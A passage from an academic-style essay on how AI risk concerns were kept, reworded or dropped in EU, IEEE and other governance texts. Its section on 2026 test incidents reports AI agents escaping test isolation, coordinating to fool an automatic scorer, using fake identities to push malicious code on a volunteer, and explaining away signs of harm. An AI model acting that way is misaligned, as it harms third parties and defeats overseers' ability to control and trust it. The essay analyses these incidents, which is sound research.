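Hugging Face's complaint about speculation is partly practical, because large developers can afford staff to study unlikely disasters, while small firms and volunteer groups need shared research, which is scarce where scientists disagree. The chairs responded in part by limiting who has to do the work. They wrote the second draft assuming that only a few models would qualify, and in the final text they allowed smaller companies simpler reporting. They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a serious risk. NIST's generative AI profile took the opposite approach and left out risks without existing evidence.

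Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act leaves the uncertainty about systemic risk unresolved and builds it into the law as a flexible category. The dispute over discrimination supports this argument, since the same definition led to four different lists in eight months. A fixed list would have been easier to comply with, but one written in 2021, before ChatGPT, would probably have left out most of what the code now covers.

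Defenders of the code can argue that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination. An employer's hiring software counts as high-risk, whatever model it runs on, and has to meet rules on bias. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because the 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules, which will take effect well after the part of the law that deals with loss of control.

Torchio and Goodger mainly criticised the code's reporting schedule and the AI Office's staffing. Companies have to give the AI Office a full report only when they release a model, so a dangerous one could be in use inside a laboratory for months before a regulator reads about it. The chairs removed protections for whistleblowers from the final version, although a separate EU directive still covers them. Torchio and Goodger wanted the AI Office to hire more technical experts, and compared it with Britain's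 AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees. Even so, they called the code an "acceptable compromise". A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, was more positive and said they had never seen such good lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies.

The Commission gave signatories a year's grace and promised to be more lenient with them over fines. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not seem to have fined anyone over a systemic risk yet, but it has had the power for only four months. The code is due for review by 2027, and Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to use the review to require interim reports before release, restore the whistleblower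 protections and add discrimination to the list of risks.

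## Tests and incidents as a new source of alarm

By 2 August 2026, when the Commission's new enforcement powers began, two AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Three more cases followed by late September. Most classic studies of social amplification start with an accident, but AI had lacked a famous one. From 2014 to 2023 the alarm came mostly from warnings, and Neri and Cozman found that experts rather than disasters had changed how people saw the risk.

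Tests had begun to replace warnings before these incidents. In a typical test, an evaluator asks a model to break into a simulated network and records how far it gets. The result comes with a method and a number, and another team can try to repeat it. Such results suited institutions that had rejected warnings for lack of evidence, as NIST had in its 2024 profile. A committee member who wanted a clause on loss of control could now cite a test result instead of a warning from a public figure such as Stephen Hawking.

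### Official testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests companies' models and reports its findings to ministers and the public, which can amplify concern about AI risks.

On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before its American counterpart also lost "safety" from its name. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the UK institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw a turn towards defence and national security.

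The press release, the version most journalists would read, did not mention loss of control, but the government had kept the concern. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) warned Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute*, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Kyle's source for that warning was the first *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments had requested at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The UK institute helps run the secretariat. Clara Neppel of the IEEE was a senior adviser, as were Hinton, Russell and Schaake. Reviewers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers had full control of the text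 and recommended no policies.

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable models. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered, and expected other reviews, including one by a UN panel, to address them. This choice of scope removed privacy from the most authoritative review of AI risk, although nobody had shown that privacy mattered less. Critics who had cited the first edition against the third draft of the EU code cannot cite the second in the same way.

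The writers described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous capabilities.

### Five cases in two months

All the incidents that became public between July and September 2026 happened during tests of models' hacking ability.

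| Whose models | Made public | How the models reached the internet | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | They got around the controls meant to isolate them | Hugging Face, whose systems they entered |
| Anthropic | 30 July; a fourth incident in September | A setup error in a contractor's test | Anthropic, while searching old records |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in tests by the UK institute | 4 August | The institute had allowed it | The institute's security staff |
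| Meta | 5 August | A setup error by the same contractor | The contractor |
| Google | September | An unintended connection in the same contractor's test | The contractor |

OpenAI (2026) called its case an "unprecedented cyber incident". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

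OpenAI first said its models had been looking for the test's answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was pointless because the company's scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get past.

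The UK institute's case involved the most deception of people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs, in ten of which an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst run, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute admitted that its own choices had contributed. It had switched off the developers' safeguards, had not told the agents what was off limits online and had not set up live monitoring. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed.

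These cases are not five independent pieces of evidence, because the same contractor, a security firm called Irregular, built the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Irregular called Meta's problem "the exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the setup errors at Anthropic and Meta from OpenAI's case, in which an agent found its own way onto the internet.

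The wave of attacks reported in July and August was also less sudden than it looked, because part of it came from companies looking for incidents for the first time. Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and found incidents dating back to January. Google's happened in May.

### Alarming headlines and a mild first account

Headline writers in 2014 had mostly left out information, but some in 2026 added a claim that a model had escaped. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported on a disclosure in which Anthropic had written that its model, Claude, never deliberately tried to leave its test environment. The dramatic headline of *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) was better justified, because OpenAI's models did break out.

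Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), turned out to be too mild. The company blamed operational failure more than any fault in the models' conduct. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and thought they had "arguably reasonably" believed it.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. Its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. They found "biased reasoning", in which a model explained away signs that its targets were real, and "recklessness", a readiness to do harm to finish a task. In the worst case, stronger hints that the targets were real made a model called Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found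 no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight in any of the incidents.

In practice, the answer to Arie Rip's question about what counts as "amplified" therefore changed within six weeks. Much of the press coverage looked exaggerated compared with Anthropic's July account. Compared with the September account, the headlines were still wrong about an escape but more accurate about how worrying the behaviour was.

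### What the incidents caused

The clearest effects were on testing. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble, and later set conditions for contractors that test unreleased models without safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made in the month after the first disclosure. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. The UK institute said it would monitor tests as they ran, require a reason for any internet access and check that each task could be solved as intended.

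An auditor could verify most of these measures, but they govern what a model can access and who monitors it. They do not remove a model's readiness to do harm in pursuit of a task. The IEEE's fail-safe standard has the same limit.

The incidents' effect on public opinion is harder to isolate. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the first disclosure prompted new calls for curbs on AI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) linked the incidents and the warnings from AI developers to growing fears for humanity's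 survival. It also mentioned that a bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported a slowdown.

Kasperson and colleagues included resignations on grounds of conscience among their examples of alarming events. Here the resignations and the incidents came within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much of the attention each produced. Coxon complained that the leading companies were behaving irresponsibly, and he could have said so without the break-ins.

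On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not. The promise to share alerts closely fits the summer's events, but the call also continued a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park. The incidents therefore probably had more influence on what the call contained than on whether it was made.

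Other measures were already under way. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the review, had given 2 August as the start of EU enforcement before any of these cases became public. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure testing facilities and the assessment of loss of control as research priorities. It came out in July, and researchers from many institutions are unlikely to have agreed on its list in the few days after OpenAI's disclosure.

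### Who has to report an incident

Aviation regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and several bodies want something similar for AI. Under the EU code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline does little good if poor monitoring keeps a company from noticing the breach.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, which gives regulators a stronger claim to a report than they might have after a future incident involving only unreleased models. Torchio and Goodger had warned about this pre-release gap in 2025.

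The OECD published a common format for incident reports in 2025 and runs a monitor that gathers cases from the news. The monitor has at least two entries for Meta's incident, both dated 6 August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property and disruption of operations. Software wrote the summaries, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its views. But anyone counting entries would count one incident twice and find conflicting accounts of its severity.

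The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios. The summer's events would have given officials a good example to discuss, but the two countries already had enough reason to want a channel because they were rivals developing the same technology.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Britain's national standards body, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It put catastrophic and existential risks in a separate category and described the conditions that could trigger them as "insufficiently understood". Its definition of an incident requires actual consequences, such as injury or lost property,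 so the UK institute's case might count only as a near miss.

### Evidence or amplification?

The organisations that measure AI risk also publicise it, and some benefit from the publicity. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). OpenAI called an incident of its own a "warning shot" for the world. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the new models.

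The facts don't fit well with the theory that the incidents were publicity stunts. Google learned of its incidents in late July but said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September, which would be odd if it wanted attention. An industry analyst quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, said the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and would lose their makers business. Hugging Face, which had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products, had also detected the intrusion before OpenAI admitted to it.

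The break-ins were real, but accurate figures can still mislead people about how common the behaviour is. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs in the institute's tests, or about one in five. The institute had given Mythos 5 open internet access and a very hard task, while in most of the runs Anthropic searched, the model did not reach the internet and was not meant to. A campaigner could accurately quote the higher rate and a company the lower one, but neither is an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

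Independent checking helps, but companies set its limits. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Redwood's chief scientist had published a long list of questions OpenAI had not answered. OpenAI then invited Redwood and METR to investigate and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, but asked them to cover only one week. They corrected OpenAI's account, which is a strong argument for such reviews. The UK institute also depends on companies for access to their models, and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute.

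Tests can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release but did not find signs of misconduct this serious. When its researchers later recreated part of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the researchers could not tell how the models would behave on the real internet.

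## Which concerns lasted, and the competing explanations

The break-ins of 2026 came too late to influence most of the documents in this history, so their drafters had other reasons for what they included. The EU had finished its code of practice a year earlier, and the main ethics guidelines were already five to nine years old.

The table compares the final texts with the public warnings and with the IEEE's 2016 draft, which covered most of these concerns. "Dropped" means the concern doesn't appear in the final texts, whether or not anyone deleted it. "Reworded" includes concerns that appear in a narrower or much weaker form.

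| Concern | Early guidelines, 2017–2021 | Voluntary standards and frameworks | Government-backed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by superintelligence | Dropped, apart from an EU footnote on AGI | Dropped | Reworded: large-scale harm (EU), AI seizing control (China) |
| Loss of control | Dropped by most; the European Parliament reworded it | Reworded: taking over from an automated system | Kept |
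| Ability to shut down | Dropped by the IEEE; the OECD added it in 2024 | Reworded: stopping safely after a fault | Kept |
| Weapons-related misuse | Reworded: misuse in general | Kept by NIST | Kept |
| Autonomous weapons | Dropped by the IEEE; kept by the EU's expert group | Dropped | Dropped: the AI Act excludes military AI |
| Pause in development | Too early: the pause letter dates from 2023 | Reworded: stop where "catastrophic risks are present" | Reworded: make the risk acceptable before going ahead |
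| Moral status of AI | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Bias | Kept | Kept | Kept for high-risk uses; weaker in the EU code |
| Privacy | Kept | Kept | Reworded: weaker in the EU code |
| Jobs | Reworded: lost skills and economic harm | Dropped | Reworded: fair hiring |

Some of these entries leave out a lot. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the EU code requires a company to repeat its assessment until every risk is acceptable. That could delay one model, but it would not bring about the industry-wide halt that the pause letter demanded. The EU's rules on hiring software may protect an applicant from discrimination, but they do not help someone whose job no longer exists.

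A concern can change even when it is kept. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) lists two recent standards, IEEE 7003 and ISO/IEC TS 12791, that help engineers find and treat bias. But an earlier ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Engineers can measure whether a program makes more mistakes about women than about men, but deciding what result would be fair is harder, and countries disagree about it. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain.

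The moral status of AI is the only concern that all three kinds of document dropped. In 2016, the IEEE committee on superintelligence told researchers to expect questions about "the moral weight of certain AI systems themselves". The first edition's summary instead places autonomous systems under property law. Something can be property and still have moral weight, as with dogs, which the law treats as property but protects from cruelty. However, only the property classification remained. China's framework mentions self-aware AI, but as a danger to people.

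### Five explanations that predict different things

The social amplification framework explains this pattern by who passed the message on. Kasperson and colleagues argued that people and institutions that relay a message about risk change it to suit their rules, role and audience. On this account, engineers keep the concern about off switches because they know how to build them, ethics panels keep fairness because the public expects it of them, and regulators keep large-scale harm because they have a duty to protect people.

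This fits nearly every cell, but that is as much a weakness as a strength, because the framework can describe almost any outcome in hindsight. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory could ever predict specific responses. The old objection that nobody knows the true size of the risk matters less here, because the table compares texts with one another. Still, the framework is useful only if it predicts something that the competing explanations do not.

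| Explanation | Its distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Social amplification | The same people word a warning differently for different audiences, even if the rules, money and evidence stay the same |
| Mandate | A committee includes what falls within its remit and what somebody can check, however frightening or costly it is |
| Interests | Committees weaken whatever would cost their corporate members most, even if it is easy to check |
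| Advocacy | A concern appears where its supporters hold seats, and fades where they don't |
| Learning | A concern enters every kind of document soon after good evidence for it appears, and not before |

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which choose whom to kill, are easy to picture and dread. The IEEE's 2016 chapter on them covered eleven issues in twelve pages, while the chapter on superintelligence covered four in seven. The weapons committee warned that these machines could escalate conflicts quickly and that an attacker could use them without being identified. It called for meaningful human control and for audit trails to prove that humans had it. The first edition, published in 2019, left out the weapons chapter.

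Kasperson and colleagues called dramatisation a powerful source of amplification, so on that point alone the chapter should have done well. A defender of the framework could reply that an engineering society avoids the subject because some of its members build weapons and others refuse to. But if the IEEE had kept the chapter, the same defender could have said that engineers feel responsible for what they build. The case doesn't support the framework, because the framework fits either outcome.

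The competing explanations account for the chapter's omission little better. *Ethically Aligned Design* did not require its contents to be checkable, and an audit trail is checkable anyway. The committee also complained that no standards existed for verifying the design of autonomous weapons, a gap that a standards body could have tried to fill. If advocacy determined which concerns lasted, the chapter should have survived, because its supporters were well placed. Richard Mallah, who had chaired the weapons committee in 2016, was on the initiative's executive committee in 2019, and Peter Asaro was leading the chapter. Learning would explain the omission only if the evidence of danger had weakened in those three years, and nothing suggests that it had.

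The arms industry may have put pressure on the IEEE, but there is no sign of it in the IEEE's published record. In Europe, *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that several experts on JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's standards, had past or present links to militaries, NATO or intelligence services. The committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, could not recall any instance of a military agenda. Legislators had already excluded military AI from the Act, so such an agenda was unnecessary, and the committee's mandate fully explains why its standards don't cover military AI.

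The IEEE's official explanation, "timing reasons", still fits its case better than any of the five theories because it also accounts for the missing chapter on extended reality, a subject few people fear. The IEEE did return to autonomous weapons. A group working under its Standards Association published a document on the challenges they pose in 2021, and a successor group wrote IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper on military uses of AI. The white paper is meant to help people work out who is responsible for each decision over a system's lifetime.

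The 2024 title uses the phrase "defense applications" rather than "weapons". The social amplification framework would predict that engineers turn a frightening object into a series of decisions, each with a responsible person. The mandate theory would predict the same, because an auditor can check who signed off on a decision. The weapons case counts against the simple idea that dread always decides which concerns last, but it doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

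### Who sits on the committees

The interests theory depends on companies having enough people on the committees. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members for JTC 21, but Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who seemed to be involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
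| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent. The search found 143 experts, at most about seven in ten of the more than 200 reported by the European Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to advertise their role. That is doubtful, because consultants who sell expertise have an obvious reason to list committee work on LinkedIn. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) described the 143 simply as the members taking part, so the press again omitted a qualification.

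The European Commission has given two accounts of who takes part. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It later replied to the EU's Ombudsman by citing a questionnaire from spring 2025 showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people had answered the questionnaire.

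These claims conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on whether consultants count as independent. If they do, corporate employees make up only 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample. But some consultants work for technology companies, and consultants don't have to declare their clients.

Industry is more heavily represented on the national committees, which decide how each country votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry supplied more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch committees on AI. Civil society supplied 4 percent of the French members and two of the 89 British members. The most recent figures the Observatory could find for the international committees came from a 2004 study of ISO, where industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 percent.

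Counting members probably understates the influence of large companies. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert recalled people from seven countries giving much the same opinion before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Another expert told Roberts and Ziosi that large companies pay specialists to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

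Other groups hold some important posts, however. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management standards. Trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and consumer representatives attend every working group. The EU pays for part of this, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer body's work on all kinds of standards. The Commission also defends industry's presence, arguing that if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, companies that make AI could not take part and the committee would lose people who know how the systems work.

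The clearest test of corporate power was the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. An expert on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies had pushed hard for Europe to adopt this standard for quality management. The expert said the standard's definition of risk would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Companies had supplied the text that everyone started from, but the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and Europe wrote its own.

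None of this shows that companies kept catastrophic risk out of standards. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards work. Google and Microsoft do attend, and they may well prefer weak rules on powerful models, but nobody has published a record of either company opposing a clause on loss of control. Roberts and Ziosi studied only bias in language models and warn against applying their findings to every other subject.

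### Loss of control

Most early guidelines left out loss of control, but the EU code requires developers of the most capable models to assess it if they sign its safety chapter. The social amplification framework could explain this difference by the role of the code's drafters, which did differ from that of the earlier panels. But it doesn't explain how the drafters came to have that role or why they used it to include this risk.

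JTC 21 and the code's drafters worked under the same law in the same years, and large companies lobbied both groups or took part in their work. Their mandates differed, however. The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk uses of AI, while the code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. Legislators had made this division before either group finished a text, and it explains most of why the code's safety chapter names loss of control and JTC 21's main programme has no equivalent.

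The rules on the form of standards support the same conclusion. The European Commission checks that a harmonised standard has reproducible tests and that its requirements concern the product, not the maker's competence or resources. A clause on whether staff are ready to stop a dangerous project would be unlikely to pass, but the code can include commitments of that kind.

The legal mandate also helps explain why the chairs chose this risk, because recital 110 of the Act mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent. But the same recital mentions harmful bias, which the chairs took off the main list, so the Act's wording explains only part of their choice. A legal mandate also doesn't explain China's framework, which warns that AI might seize control although no one has to pass a test for that risk.

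If companies' interests explain which concerns lasted, companies should have tried to weaken the rules on their most valuable products, and they did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that companies publicly called for regulation while privately resisting any rules on foundation models, the large models that others build on. That year, 66 percent of the meetings on AI held by members of the European Parliament were with corporate interests. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, campaigners named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies with privileged access to the drafting of the code.

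Yet loss of control stayed on the main list, while discrimination was removed. The interests theory can explain this if companies found loss of control cheaper to address, but that needs independent evidence of what each duty would cost. Without that evidence, the theory could explain any outcome by assuming that whatever stayed in the text was cheap, which would make it as flexible as the theory it is supposed to replace.

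A subtler version of the interests theory concerns how the warnings describe AI. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by prominent commentators, ten of them predicting catastrophe. They argue that such writing treats AI as an agent and hides the people who build it. If the code's drafters had adopted that view, they should have written about dangerous machines and said little about companies. They did describe a model that might resist its operators, but they gave every duty to the company that makes it.

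The advocacy explanation has better evidence. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe how the study of existential risk received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists and how its ideas reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General. They are critics of the field's dominant school, which they consider unrepresentative of what most people value. The Commission also appointed Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, as one of the code's chairs.

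The theory also explains why this network did better in some places than others. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in standards work, whereas the code's chairs went from first draft to final text in eight months. A small, committed group can get much more done when someone puts it in charge than when its members must first spend that long learning the procedure.

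But supporters with committee seats don't always get their way, as the IEEE's missing chapters show. The moral status of AI is another problem for the theory. Cremer and Kemp trace the dominant school partly to transhumanism, which values new forms of life, including digital ones. The IEEE's 2016 sentence on moral weight cited Anders Sandberg, of Bostrom's institute. If having advocates were enough to keep a concern in the documents, this one should have lasted somewhere.

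Learning from new evidence explains part of the timing, since the leading developers already had tests for dangerous capabilities when the chairs wrote the code. But if better evidence were enough, loss of control should have entered other documents at about the same time, and NIST left speculative risks from advanced systems out of its profile that same year. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, NIST had told developers to stop where catastrophic risks were present. Discrimination had far more documented victims than loss of control and still lost its place on the code's main list. A test that developers could run before release apparently helped a concern more than evidence of harm did.

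### What is left for social amplification

The framework works best for the row about extinction. The signatories of the 2015 letter and the IEEE's committee in 2016 both avoided the word, even though neither group had to write checkable requirements and many of the people involved took the danger seriously. In the spring of 2023, Eric Horvitz signed a letter that left extinction out and a statement that was almost entirely about it. His signatures fit the same pattern, since the evidence and corporate interests are unlikely to have changed much between the two.

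Advocates who soften a warning to win over engineers are guessing what engineers will accept, even if they would call it tactics. Kasperson and colleagues included that kind of guess in their account of how messages change. Their framework therefore explains why the most frightening language tended to disappear on the way into professional documents, often before a committee had edited it.

The 1988 article's framework describes much of the rest without explaining it. It offers terms for the new institutes, the return of autonomous weapons under a milder title and the move of loss of control into the code, but those terms would have fit the opposite outcomes equally well. Explaining the contents of technical standards requires the mandate theory, which makes firmer predictions about them. The 1988 article does include institutional rules, so a defender could claim mandate as part of the framework,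 but the predictions would still come from the rival theory.

Advocacy is needed to explain the use of particular words, such as the IEEE committee's "corrigible", which came from a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Industry interests best explain why the EU's expert group gave up its "red lines", since members from industry had pushed to remove the term.

The demotion of discrimination in the code's third draft is the hardest change to attribute to one cause. The chairs' literal reading of the Act could explain it, but so could pressure from companies or a shortage of tests that a developer could run in advance. Dated records could help distinguish between these causes. If a company requested the change before the chairs had settled on their legal reading, that would support the explanation based on interests. Legal advice that came before the lobbying would support the explanation based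 on mandate.
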